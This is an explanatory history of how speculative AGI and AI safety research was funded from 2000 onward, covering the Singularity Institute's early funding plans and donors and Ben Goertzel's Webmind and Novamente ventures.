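# How speculative, far-future AI research was funded: why institutions declined and which donors paid instead

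## What the research was and where a charity's money comes from

Speculative research is work whose chance of success nobody can estimate from past results and whose benefit, if any, is decades away. In 2000, a few small organisations began asking for money to do speculative research on building machines more intelligent than people, or on making such machines safe. Almost no scientist or charity took the aim seriously at the time. Science agencies and humanitarian charities seldom fund such work, and most of the early money came from a handful of rich individuals. Foundations and people who had grown rich from AI followed later.

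One of the first of these organisations was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013. On its tax returns for 2000 to 2006, the institute said its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", using both adjectives in a technical sense.

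### What the early organisations proposed

The institute took the word "Singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper first given at a NASA-sponsored symposium, used it for the moment when technology creates intelligence greater than human. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and thought it might come about through AI, computer networks, brain-computer links or biology. The institute's early texts use the word in this narrow sense, but it later picked up so many other associations that Yudkowsky advised readers to forget it.

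The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. If a machine surpassed people in every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes a seed AI as a program that begins less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. It uses the intelligence gained from each redesign to make the next one, and continues until it surpasses people. The plan appeals to a small organisation because its staff have to write only the first version. After the institute's founding, Yudkowsky added a note saying that a private team might manage this with fewer resources than he had previously thought.

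"Friendly AI" was the institute's name for a superhuman AI whose goals stay good for humanity. In a 2001 notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky listed Friendly AI and seed AI as subjects of study, and said the institute's long-term purpose was to build the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. He later used a thought experiment to explain why an AI's starting goals matter. In it, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not currently want people to die. In the same way, an AI able to edit itself precisely would tend to reject edits that changed its goals. If that is right, whoever sets the goals of the first such machine may decide a great deal for everyone else, and a mistake could be permanent.

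That possibility makes AI a source of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's future. Vinge had already named extinction as a possible outcome of the Singularity. *The Plan to Singularity*, however, treated nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, as the main danger and AI as the remedy. Yudkowsky wanted a superhuman AI in place before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. Within a couple of years, the institute was asking donors to pay for a machine that it regarded as both a protection against catastrophe and a possible cause of one.

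Other researchers called a similar goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of mental work that people do. "Narrow AI", by contrast, is a program for one task, such as chess or medical diagnosis. Goertzel (2023) recounts in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that the term AGI spread through a book he co-edited in the mid-2000s and a later conference series, and that he and his colleagues learned only afterward that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. AGI and seed AI are not interchangeable terms, because AGI need not exceed human ability and a seed AI starts out short of it.

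AGI has no precise, agreed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several. Gubrud defined it as systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can work wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The paper also cites press reports that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Researchers can work with a loose definition, as biologists do with "life", but it makes it harder for funders to tell whether they got what they paid for.

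### Three ways in which the work was speculative

Nobody knew the odds of success, because no one had built a seed AI or anything close to it, and so there was no record of successes and failures to calculate them from. Existing forecasts had a poor history. Good had thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. Vinge repeated the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

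People disagreed even about the hardware, the part of the problem that is easiest to measure. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Another minority suspected the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion.

The software raised the harder question of whether each round of self-improvement yields enough to drive the next. As a toy calculation, suppose the first round adds an amount *g* to a program's ability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is below 1, the total gain can never exceed *g*/(1 − *r*), and the program levels off, perhaps far below human ability. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains add up without limit. In 2000, nobody had measured anything like *r* for a program of this kind.

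This matters to a funder who compares projects by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. When the whole future of humanity is at stake and the probability might be one in ten or one in a billion, that sum can be almost any size.

The payoff was also distant, though the proponents, unlike nearly everyone else, expected it soon. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date for a seed AI and preferred 2005, but he called this a deadline for beating nanotechnology, not the most likely date. The year 2010 passed without a seed AI. A funder who expected the work to take decades would also have had little to inspect along the way. A vaccination programme can count vaccinated children after a year, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a seed AI that has not yet begun to improve itself ever will.

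Finally, there were no accepted experts to ask. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that popularised the term, Pennachin and Goertzel admitted that AGI was not a mature field. Its reputation had sunk so low, they wrote, that people treated the aim like building a perpetual motion machine. They thought the comparison unfair, because physical laws strongly imply that perpetual motion is impossible, while no known law rules out AGI. They also conceded that researchers' intuitions about their AI projects are "highly chancy", and that a good share of the book's contributors had to be wrong on important points because they contradicted one another.

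Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a later volume on the theory of AGI describes the history behind that reputation. Early attempts at human-level AI, such as the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation project, missed their goals. Mainstream researchers grew wary of very ambitious work and turned to well-defined problems. Some of them regard the change as an improvement because it replaced intuition with theorems and hard experimental evidence. Wang and Goertzel regard it as a damaging retreat, but both were building their own AGI systems and had reason to see it that way. They acknowledge that AGI researchers had no single accepted theory and no consensus on exact goals or methods.

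A funder looking for someone to review a proposal in those years had few good options. Mainstream AI researchers were respected, but they worked on other problems, and many distrusted the aim of this research. The people who knew the proposals well were mostly either making them or competing for the same money.

### Who could have paid

Five types of funder could in principle support this kind of research. They differ in who decides whether to fund it and who can hold that person accountable.

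| Payer | Who decides | What the decider must justify | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government science agency | Officials, usually with advice from scientists who review the proposals | That the work is sound and a proper use of public money | The agency's leadership and, through it, the legislature |
| Private foundation | The board, often members of the founding family, and its staff | That the grant serves a charitable purpose and fits the foundation's own aims | The board and the tax authority |
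| Operating charity | Managers and the board | That the money goes to the programmes for which donors gave it | Donors and the tax authority |
| Investor | A fund's partners, or a person investing their own money | That the likely financial return is worth the risk | The people whose money the fund holds |
| Individual donor | The donor | Nothing beyond the donor's own wish to give | Nobody |

Unknown odds, a distant payoff and a lack of referees trouble these funders to different degrees. A science agency official needs reviewers whose judgement others will accept. Investors can accept long odds (venture capitalists expect most of their companies to fail), but they need something to sell within a few years and a share of the proceeds. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, and Yudkowsky doubted that any venture capitalist would back people who treated profit as a side effect. Foundations have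 more freedom, but many are bound by written aims that exclude anything unfamiliar.

An individual giving away their own money can act on a private conviction without persuading a committee. Individuals also give the most. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) attributes $394.2 billion of that year's private gifts to American charities, or about 64 percent, to living individuals, and $117.15 billion, or 19 percent, to foundations. These figures exclude government money, and very little of the total goes to speculative science. Religious organisations alone received $151.58 billion. Still, a research group that needs a few hundred thousand dollars a year needs only one or two unusual donors among a very large number.

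A charity may spend a restricted gift only on the project the donor named, but it may spend an unrestricted gift as it judges best, whether on research, rent or salaries. A young organisation whose plans change every year has reason to prefer unrestricted money, and Yudkowsky expected to get it more easily from individuals than from foundations.

### Public charities, private foundations and the Form 990

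American tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities, and this affects who can give to whom. Both are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after a section of the tax code. They pay no federal income tax on their charitable income, and their donors can deduct their gifts. *Life cycle of a public charity/private foundation*, a guide from the IRS, the US tax agency, explains the difference. A private foundation typically has one major source of money, usually a family or a company, and most foundations exist chiefly to make grants. A public charity is typically a church, school or hospital, or an organisation that raises money from many sources and runs its own programmes.

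A new charity counts as a private foundation unless it requests and qualifies for public charity status, as the IRS's *EO operational requirements* explains. Lawmakers put foundations under tighter rules because the public sees less of what they do. The IRS's *The wonderful world of foundation classification*, a training course from the late 2000s, lists the main burdens: a tax on investment income, strict limits on dealings with insiders, a minimum payout each year, and restrictions on business holdings and certain investments. Under the rules it describes, donors could deduct gifts to a public charity up to 50 percent of their adjusted gross income, but gifts to a private foundation only up to 30 percent.

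Public charity status helped a small research group by making gifts more attractive to rich donors and grants easier to get, since foundations by custom give to public charities and rarely to one another. The Singularity Institute had this status within nine months of its founding. Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, announced it on 8 April and invited donations by cheque or PayPal. A charity of this type must normally show that its support comes from a broad enough base.

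Charities also have to report publicly on their work and finances, which is why outsiders know as much as they do about these organisations. Most file an annual return, Form 990, that lists their income, spending, assets, stated purpose and senior staff's pay. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications* explains that they must let anyone inspect the return for three years, and several archives keep copies for much longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, gives its mission as ensuring that creating smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", which is very different from the promise to build such an intelligence. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, from the news organisation's archive of these returns, shows that the institute took in $1.53 million that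 year and spent $6.51 million, so most of its spending came from money it had received earlier. It had $16.5 million in assets at the end of the year.

A public charity can leave its donors' names and addresses off the public copy of the form. A private foundation must disclose them and also lists the grants it pays, so the record of foundation money is fairly complete. Individual donors mattered most in the early years, but their gifts are often known only because the donor or the recipient chose to announce them.

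### Why humanitarian charities are seldom funders

Most large humanitarian organisations depend on donors themselves, so even a budget in the hundreds of millions leaves less room for speculative research than outsiders sometimes suppose. They collect money from the public, governments and foundations and spend it on their own programmes, such as food, shelter, clinics and clean water. Much of it is restricted to a particular country or emergency, and spending it on AI research would break the charity's agreement with the donor. The unrestricted part pays for offices, staff and reserves, and its donors gave it believing it would help people in need now.

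Some of these charities do make grants, but usually to local partners that carry out part of the charity's own work. Even a manager who found the case for AI research convincing would have to explain to donors why their money had gone to a research institute in California and not to the refugees in the appeal. A relief charity's rejection or silence is therefore weak evidence about an AI project's merits. A refusal from a foundation or a science agency, whose job is to choose among outside proposals, is stronger evidence.

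Nine cases between 2000 and 2026 show who paid for speculative AI research, why they paid, and on what terms. The first two are the Singularity Institute's initial funding plan and Ben Goertzel's AGI projects, which drew on investors, contracts, grants and a sale of digital tokens. The third is how science agencies treat risky proposals, which helps explain why they funded so little of this work. The investor Peter Thiel became the institute's best-known backer, while GiveWell, a group that recommends charities to donors, declined to recommend it. Elon Musk's gifts in 2015 brought far larger sums into the field. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, made such giving regular. The last case covers Jeffrey Epstein and Sam Bankman-Fried, donors who brought disgrace or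 sudden loss to their recipients.

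## The Singularity Institute's first plan for money, 1999-2005

In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, written almost a year before he co-founded the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (1999) asked a mailing list about the early funders, volunteers and legal status of two similar small nonprofits. The Extropy Institute promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, and the Foresight Institute studied nanotechnology.

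Four months later, Yudkowsky (2000) published his own plan and announced it in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. The plan was about as long as a short book and covered technology, organisation, publicity and start-up costs. Its chapters on money considered who might pay, what each funder would want and how much the institute would need.

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so he did not expect a charity to pay for a whole AI. He planned for the institute to pay a few programmers to start two open-source projects, a programming language called Flare and a basic AI architecture called Aicore. Aicore would first be useful as a tool that made software cheaper to write and debug. He expected companies to adopt it for that reason, and an industry to grow around it and improve it at its own expense. The institute would then use the improved version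 to build a seed AI, and would need very large sums only near the end, for the last stage of development and to rent a supercomputer.

### Foundations first, rich individuals later

Yudkowsky expected nearly all the money for the early and middle stages to come from private foundations and wealthy individuals. He thought foundations might be the best hope at the start because they publish their funding criteria, so a group without rich friends could write a proposal and follow it up by telephone. He also considered letting volunteers draft proposals together, as open-source programmers share code, and submitting the good ones.

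The trouble with foundations was that most had narrow charters and tied their grants to a particular project. Grants for general running costs were much rarer. Yudkowsky called money "optimable" if the institute could spend it on whatever would do the most good at the time. Most foundation grants were "non-optimable", because the foundation had already decided how the money would be spent.

These terms correspond roughly to unrestricted and restricted money, but Yudkowsky also used them to rank projects. He thought some studies in cognitive science might help with AI without being essential to it. If a foundation would pay only for such a study, he thought the institute should take the money, but it should not spend optimable money on the study while a more important project lacked funds. He recognised that a poor organisation might therefore do its less important work first, simply because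 someone was willing to pay for it. He also expected few people to be available for the work, so a side project could take up their time even when a grant covered all its expenses.

Rich individuals could fund anything they liked, but they were harder to recruit because they did not publish funding criteria and giving was not their main business. The institute would have to reach them through publicity or private conversation. Yudkowsky assumed that an article needed at least a thousand readers to produce one helpful supporter, though readers already used to futurist ideas might produce ten times as many. Most well-known technologists discouraged unsolicited contact, so he had given up on approaching them directly. They would have to read something and get in touch themselves.

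He did not expect small donors to matter much. He wrote that even charities that sought small gifts typically got 80 percent of their money from a few large donors. He still wanted the institute to accept small gifts, and suggested telling donors what their money had bought, such as a computer for the Flare project. He saw no point in paid membership, because no reasonable fee would pay for an attempt to change the world, and charging one might put off people who wanted to help in other ways.

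Yudkowsky was less consistent about which source mattered most. In one chapter he called foundations the best bet for the early years. In another he wrote that the main strategy was to find at least one donor wealthy enough to end the institute's worries about money, and that only individuals could take it to its final stages. The two views are compatible if foundation grants were a way to survive until the institute found a rich donor.

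At the end of 1999, high technology share prices made a wealthy donor seem plausible. Yudkowsky mentioned the programmer Eric Raymond, who had just discovered that his 0.3 percent share of a newly listed Linux company was worth $36 million, which valued the whole company at $12 billion. Yudkowsky doubted that such valuations would last five years, but he hoped the institute would become the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's new millionaires. Technology shares began to collapse in March 2000, before the institute had incorporated.

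### The Teacher AI

If foundations would not pay for Aicore, the institute could offer them a project closer to their aims. Yudkowsky's example was a "Teacher AI" that would teach children mathematics, from arithmetic to calculus, and make it enjoyable. Many more foundations had charters that would cover an educational project than a general AI architecture. The institute could develop Aicore as part of the Teacher and keep it afterwards.

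He called this a last resort because it would divert research talent, delay the first release and make failure considerably more likely. Delay was especially serious to him because he believed he was racing against nanotechnological weapons. But he thought it honest to mention Teacher AIs in proposals as a later benefit of the work, since he intended to build them.

The example shows that a restricted grant can change what an organization works on, as well as limit how it moves money between budget lines. A foundation that paid for software to teach mathematics would have expected the institute to deliver it, and the institute would have had to become an educational software project for some years.

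### The case against venture capital

Yudkowsky's first objection to starting a company instead was the time it would take. A start-up needed years of work and had, by his estimate, a 90 percent chance of failure. Even if it succeeded, the founders could turn to the real project only after the company went public, by which time "the planet will probably have fried".

The second objection was that a venture capitalist would probably insist on keeping the code private. The project would then have ten paid developers, instead of the one paid developer and thousand volunteers an open-source project might have, and Yudkowsky thought this would probably be a net loss. Finally, the investors' goal of profit conflicted with the institute's goal of "the end of the human condition".

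Of these objections, only the conflict over purpose remained. The first came from a fear of imminent nanotechnological war, which did not happen. The second was that an investor might drive away the thousand volunteers the institute expected for open-source development, but the institute soon switched to a private team. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan as obsolete on 1 September 2000, five weeks after the founding.

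Yudkowsky had no objection to making money alongside the institute. He imagined a separate company, "Crimson Headgear Inc.", that would sell technical support for free copies of Flare, much as Red Hat did for Linux. Other companies might train or recruit Flare programmers. The founders would become rich and could then help the cause. These businesses all depended on Flare becoming popular, but the institute cancelled it in 2003.

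### What it would cost

Yudkowsky divided the institute's growth into stages by the amount of money available. He set no dates because he thought money usually arrived by chance. If, for example, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the browser company Netscape, gave ten million dollars, Yudkowsky thought the institute should skip the earlier stages.

| Stage | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
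| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 at the outset | Legal work to become a charity that could receive gifts and apply for grants |
| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| Middle term | About $10 million | Development teams, writers, a paid recruiter of volunteers and corporate users, conventions and offices |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI, research in cognitive science, mass publicity, and designs for stations in which people might survive a nanotechnological war |

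He warned that even the orders of magnitude were guesses, because he had found it very hard to learn what nonprofits of different sizes cost to run. His main comparison was the Foresight Institute, which spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff in 1999. He did not say whether his figures were yearly budgets or totals, but the comparison with one year's spending suggests they were yearly.

He gave a firmer estimate for the first two developers. About $100,000 would start the work, and $300,000 would ensure that it survived for at least three years. With around $30,000, the institute could launch and hope that more money followed. With no money, at least three part-time volunteers could begin very slowly.

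Yudkowsky disliked the cheaper versions. He distinguished a "solid operation", which has enough resources for the problems it expects, from a "shoestring operation", which relies on willpower to make up for what it lacks. A solid plan assumed that people would work at 50 percent of their greatest possible effort, while a shoestring plan assumed 90 percent and so had nothing in reserve when something went wrong. For the same reason, he wanted to pay full-time contributors rather than ask them for sacrifices. He admitted that adequate money might be so hard to find that waiting for it was riskier than starting without it.

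### Funders who might lose their nerve

Yudkowsky's worst fear about donors was that they would obstruct the project near its end. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the staff tell the board of directors that a seed AI is almost ready to run. The directors are funders who thought the Singularity "sounded cool" but never adjusted to the idea that it might happen. They lose their nerve, or interfere with the design and demand rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which Yudkowsky considered unworkable. Such a board might also do damage much earlier, for instance by stopping AI research in favour of uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer.

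The law made it hard to keep outsiders off the board. Yudkowsky understood that California let staff fill at most 49 percent of a charity's board. He most wanted himself and one other person as directors, and both would probably be employees.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to make it possible for the engineers to leave. The code would be open, and their contracts would let them resign together and join another organisation without penalty. The institute would publish its accounts, including salaries, and departing staff could take internal information such as its list of foundation contacts. The board would still control pay as usual, but it would know that the engineers could take the code elsewhere. Yudkowsky also thought donors would find open accounts easier to trust.

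The scheme had a weakness, which he partly noticed. A breakaway institute would need at least one major funder. If the original institute had followed his main strategy and relied on a single very rich donor, the engineers might have had nobody else to ask for money. Protection from funders therefore required having several, and even one was hard to find.

### The Atkinses' support

Individuals funded the institute before any foundation did. Its co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins served on its board and supported it with money and housing. The public could not donate until April 2001. Yudkowsky had worried that donors who were also directors might lose their nerve over an AI, but the institute did not have one yet.

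The best record of what the couple gave is Yudkowsky's (2002) *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, which quotes Brian Atkins's announcement that a long series of personal financial problems had forced them to end their material support. Atkins stressed that they still thought the institute well worth helping and would remain on the board. The fellowship had paid Yudkowsky $24,000 a year, and the couple had also let him live rent-free on property they owned. He estimated that replacing both would take about $32,000 a year.

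Nobody seems to have published a total for the Atkinses' gifts. If they provided the stipend and housing at that rate from the founding to the end of October 2002, those 27 months of support would have been worth about $72,000. They may have given more for other purposes. Either way, this was the shoestring operation that Yudkowsky had argued against. He had budgeted roughly $100,000 a year for two developers, but the Atkinses could support only one person, who spent most of his time on theory.

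The institute could not easily show a prospective donor either a working program or an expert's approval. Eleven days after the institute began to accept donations, *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) appeared in Wired News. It covered Yudkowsky's treatise about Friendly AI and described him as a 21-year-old who had skipped high school and college. A well-known researcher, unnamed in the article, dismissed the treatise: "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of a leading AI journal, said more mildly that making a machine reasonably intelligent was so difficult that making it friendly would be relatively easy. These opinions suggest what a foundation officer might have heard after calling a computer science department, though two opinions in a news article are not a proper review.

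The institute needed staff to produce running code. On the day the article appeared, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, told supporters that work on Flare could not start until at least one person could run it full-time. He had already asked one supporter who offered to help write part of it to wait. Atkins (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, added that the institute no longer relied on Flare and would consider a full-time volunteer as its manager. The institute launched the project that July under Dmitriy Myshkin and gave it up two years later. The institute was stuck in a loop common among small research groups: experts wanted to see a program, the institute needed paid programmers to write one, and donors who might have paid them had no expert endorsement to rely on.

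### The search for a new donor

When the Atkinses withdrew, an earlier major donor funded four more months of the fellowship, starting in November 2002. Yudkowsky planned to live on his savings if necessary, and then to look for a job that left him enough energy to continue his work part-time. He said he would regard having to take such a job as a failure.

The institute still had money in its main fund, but it had decided to pay Yudkowsky only from gifts marked for the research fellowship, because he was both a director and the research fellow. Yudkowsky said that the law did not require this. The rule protected donors from a director who might vote himself their money, but it also made the institute's central project depend on restricted gifts, even though its founder had planned to rely on money it could spend freely.

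He thought a specific fellowship that urgently needed money might appeal to foundations more than the institute as a whole had. But he now said the vast majority of large foundations were unsuitable, because their areas of interest were too narrow for a project that fitted no category, their funding cycles were so long that a grant would take many months to arrive, and the people on their committees were "afraid of looking foolish to each other".

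Only the first of these had been central to his thinking in 2000. The third is the most interesting explanation of why institutions decline. A committee member might think a strange proposal was worth a small gamble and still vote against it, because colleagues would remember who had supported it. Each member could reason this way even if most of them liked the proposal. Yudkowsky's theory was plausible, but he gave no example of a committee that had behaved like this.

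It did lead him to ask for lists of small foundations and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity through which a donor recommends grants. One or two founders often controlled these bodies and could decide quickly without answering to anyone. A family foundation is legally an institution, but one run by its founder behaves much more like an individual donor. For an unusual project, the number of people who had to agree probably mattered more than the legal form. He still considered an individual the most likely source of money.

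The public record of 2000 to 2005 contains no application from the institute to a foundation and no refusal from one. The only trace of an attempt is Yudkowsky's remark that he had asked someone to consider nominating him to Ashoka, which supports individual social entrepreneurs. He asked readers not to spoil his chances by sending in their own nominations. It is unknown whether the nomination went ahead. Charities seldom publish their rejected proposals, so the institute may have sent some that left no trace. It may also have sent very few, since nobody on its staff had fundraising as a main job. The record therefore shows that the institute got by on individual gifts while its founder expected little from large foundations, but not that foundations considered this work and turned it down.

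Readers of the appeal disagreed about what would persuade a funder. The programmer Hal Finney advised him to list what he had achieved in the past year or two, compare it with his earlier goals and set new ones for the next 12 to 24 months. Finney, in *Re: Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, also told him to get a degree, regretting that credentials often counted for more than good ideas. Another member of the list thought a doctorate would not help. In a message that Grigg (2002) quoted in *RE: The nature of academia*, he recommended writing in detail with references, in the style of a grant proposal, and demonstrating intermediate milestones. Both suggested substitutes for the track record that speculative research lacks. A degree lets a funder rely on a university's judgement of the person, while milestones let the funder partly judge the work before the final result.

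### Small gifts and a new director, 2003-2005

The plan had called for a founder with charisma and organisational talent to run the institute and phone donors. Yudkowsky had been very reluctant to do this himself. The search took years, and in April 2003 he was still telling supporters that the institute needed an executive director. It did not announce one until March 2004, when it named Tyler Emerson, whose field was nonprofit management and fundraising. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique, Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

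*The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin under its new director, listed every gift for March and April (Emerson, 2004). Edwin Evans gave $7,000, Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200, and two other people gave $200 each. Five monthly donors had also promised a combined $280 a month. If all five paid in both months, the total was $9,160, of which Evans provided 76 percent and Evans and Rauhala together about 90 percent. Two months are a small sample, but these shares are close to Yudkowsky's rule that a few large donors supply 80 percent. The monthly donations would have covered only 14 percent of Yudkowsky's old stipend.

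Emerson also announced a matched drive for what he called Yudkowsky's "subsistence salary". Large donors would match other gifts up to $10,000, so the drive could raise $20,000, or ten months of the old stipend. When the bulletin came out, one donor had pledged $2,000, and the 90-day drive could not begin until others had pledged the rest of the matching money.

These donors were funding an institute that had not started building an AI. It had confirmed two members of a future development team, including Yudkowsky, and was looking for more. But its policy was not to start any project with a major potential for existential risk until it had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity, so the theory of Friendly AI had to come first. Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had worried that timid funders would hold up a finished AI. The institute was now imposing a stricter delay on itself,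 which would have given cautious donors less to disagree with but meant a longer wait for donors who wanted visible progress.

The tax returns confirm that the institute was small. *SIAI* (2011), an independent analysis of the returns from 2002 onward, found that the institute had paid Yudkowsky through research grants until he began to receive a salary in 2006. The returns stated that, because he was also an officer, no public funds went into those grants, which fits the rule about earmarked gifts. For 2002, 2003 and 2004 the institute filed the short Form 990-EZ, which the IRS then reserved for organisations with gross receipts below $100,000 a year. It therefore took in less each year than Yudkowsky had thought necessary to get started. It still ran a surplus every year, mainly because it spent so little.

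At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,450, almost exactly what Yudkowsky had estimated it would cost to support him for a year. Its balance at the end of 2005 is uncertain, because the analysis calculated $165,284 from that year's return, but the 2006 return gives an opening balance of $95,105. The difference of $70,179 is close to the $72,000 the institute reported for its programmes in 2005, so the first balance probably omits some of those costs. Even by the lower figure, the institute's savings almost tripled in a year.

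In February 2005, early in Emerson's first full year, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Yudkowsky's plan had mentioned offices in Silicon Valley only once the institute had $100 million or more, but it moved with roughly $33,000. The move brought it closer to the technology millionaires he had always expected to depend on in the long run. In late December 2005, the investor Peter Thiel backed a new matched drive with a limit of $100,000, ten times the 2004 limit.

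Individual donors continued to dominate. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists ten contributors who have given at least $500,000 since 2000. Seven are individuals, most of them from software or cryptocurrency. The list includes Edwin Evans, who sent $7,000 in the spring of 2004, but not the Atkinses.

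## Ben Goertzel's AGI projects: investors, contracts, grants and a token sale

Ben Goertzel, the mathematician whose co-edited book popularised the term AGI, began with the kind of investor that Yudkowsky had ruled out. He later tried donations, contract work, government grants and a crypto token sale. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, he recalls asking "literally hundreds" of sources for money over several decades. Most of what is known about these efforts comes from Goertzel himself, who was usually still seeking funding when he wrote about them.

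### Webmind and the internet boom

In 1997, Goertzel and Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, started a New York company, first called Intelligenesis and later Webmind, to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. Goertzel (2001) described its funding in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, an essay he wrote a week after the company closed. Venture capitalists turned the founders down at first, so in early 1998 Pazer's family put up enough money to last about three months. Then a Wall Street Journal columnist wrote about the company, and wealthy readers invested enough to keep it going for another half-year. Yudkowsky later hoped publicity would bring a similar response, but these readers expected a return on their money.

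A friend's loan funded Webmind until early 1999, when a small Chicago venture firm invested. One of the firm's partners was a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law. Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange trading at a large Swiss bank, then became chief executive and invested a substantial sum of his own. Goertzel wrote in *Goertzel CV May 2021* that he had helped raise $21 million in all from individuals and venture firms.

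For a couple of years, investors were willing to fund the project even though nobody could estimate its chance of success. Goertzel thought only a few of them understood it, and that most saw clever people doing something exciting in the middle of a boom. One partner at the Chicago firm sold it as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see". The pitch was that investors would be very rich if the machine worked, and if it failed, they could tell people they had been in on an interesting swindle.

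In the meantime, the company needed something to sell. Its first product, the Market Predictor, used news reports as well as price data to forecast financial markets. John Rogers, a trade journalist, thought the technology could be invaluable to financial institutions. But Goertzel found that a better market predictor was almost impossible to sell, because buyers had already met too many frauds and too many clever people who were fooling themselves. Webmind moved on to software that sorted documents by topic. Both products reused pieces of the company's "AI Engine", the program that was supposed to become a thinking machine, but neither needed the engine itself. At one point Webmind had about 130 employees, no more than 45 of whom worked on the AI.

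Goertzel's team rewrote the core of the engine in 1999 and 2000. By early 2001 it had 750,000 lines of code and Goertzel considered it three-quarters finished, but it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to start teaching it.

By then the boom was over. Webmind's internet customers were laying off staff, and larger companies were putting off purchases. An overseas media company that had agreed to invest in the summer of 2000 pulled out after eight months of negotiation. Siciliano's friends offered replacement money, but much of it fell through when the news reported a minor scandal about one of them. New investors did not want their money to pay off old debts, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

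Goertzel blamed bad luck, weak marketing and his own inexperience. He wished that, at the height of the boom, he had asked for five years of funding, as companies designing new computer chips sometimes do. He also concluded that nobody could run creative research like a business, because researchers can rarely be sure which of their experiments will be useful.

### Living on contracts

Fewer than half of Webmind's AI staff carried on, at first without pay. They formed a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute, and asked for $500,000 in donations by the end of August 2001. The money would cover a year's living expenses for two scientists in the United States and twelve people in Brazil, or about $36,000 each. They expected to put a "baby digital mind" online by the end of March 2002, but it did not appear. They also argued that money from industry and universities would probably never be enough,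 because some essential parts of the work might not make money in the short run.

Goertzel also founded a company, Novamente, in 2001, which wrote software for other organisations and spent what it could spare on a new AGI design. Over the next decade it won more than 20 contracts. It built search tools for US Army intelligence, a program that extracted findings from biomedical papers for the National Institutes of Health, and virtual dogs for a company that made content for online worlds. Each customer got a working program for a particular job and had no stake in whether the AGI design progressed.

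Contracts kept a team together, but they left little time or money for anything else. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, a message to a mailing list in December 2004, Goertzel said that relying on the "minimal revenue" from consulting was proving "massively" too slow. He was promoting an $80,000 appeal by the AGI Research Institute, Novamente's nonprofit side, which had not been very active until then. The money was for pure AGI research. One milestone, due by the end of 2005, was a program that controlled a character in a simulated world and could talk to others there. The organisers hoped this would help them raise larger sums.

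Government agencies would pay Goertzel for narrow AI but not, at first, for AGI. Goertzel (2005), in *DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program*, reported that two agencies had rejected Novamente at about the same time. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave no explanation. NIST, the US standards agency, turned it down even though reviewers had given the application close to full marks in every category. Goertzel took this as proof that political connections counted as much as scientific merit.

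He also gave an explanation that did not involve favouritism. He said there was so little money for AGI-like work that every call for proposals drew many applicants, and overworked reviewers could hardly judge a complicated design from a short application. A proposal with near-perfect marks can still be rejected if enough competitors score as well. Novamente later did some government work closer to his interests, as a subcontractor to Lockheed Martin from 2010 to 2014 on a brain simulation project for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

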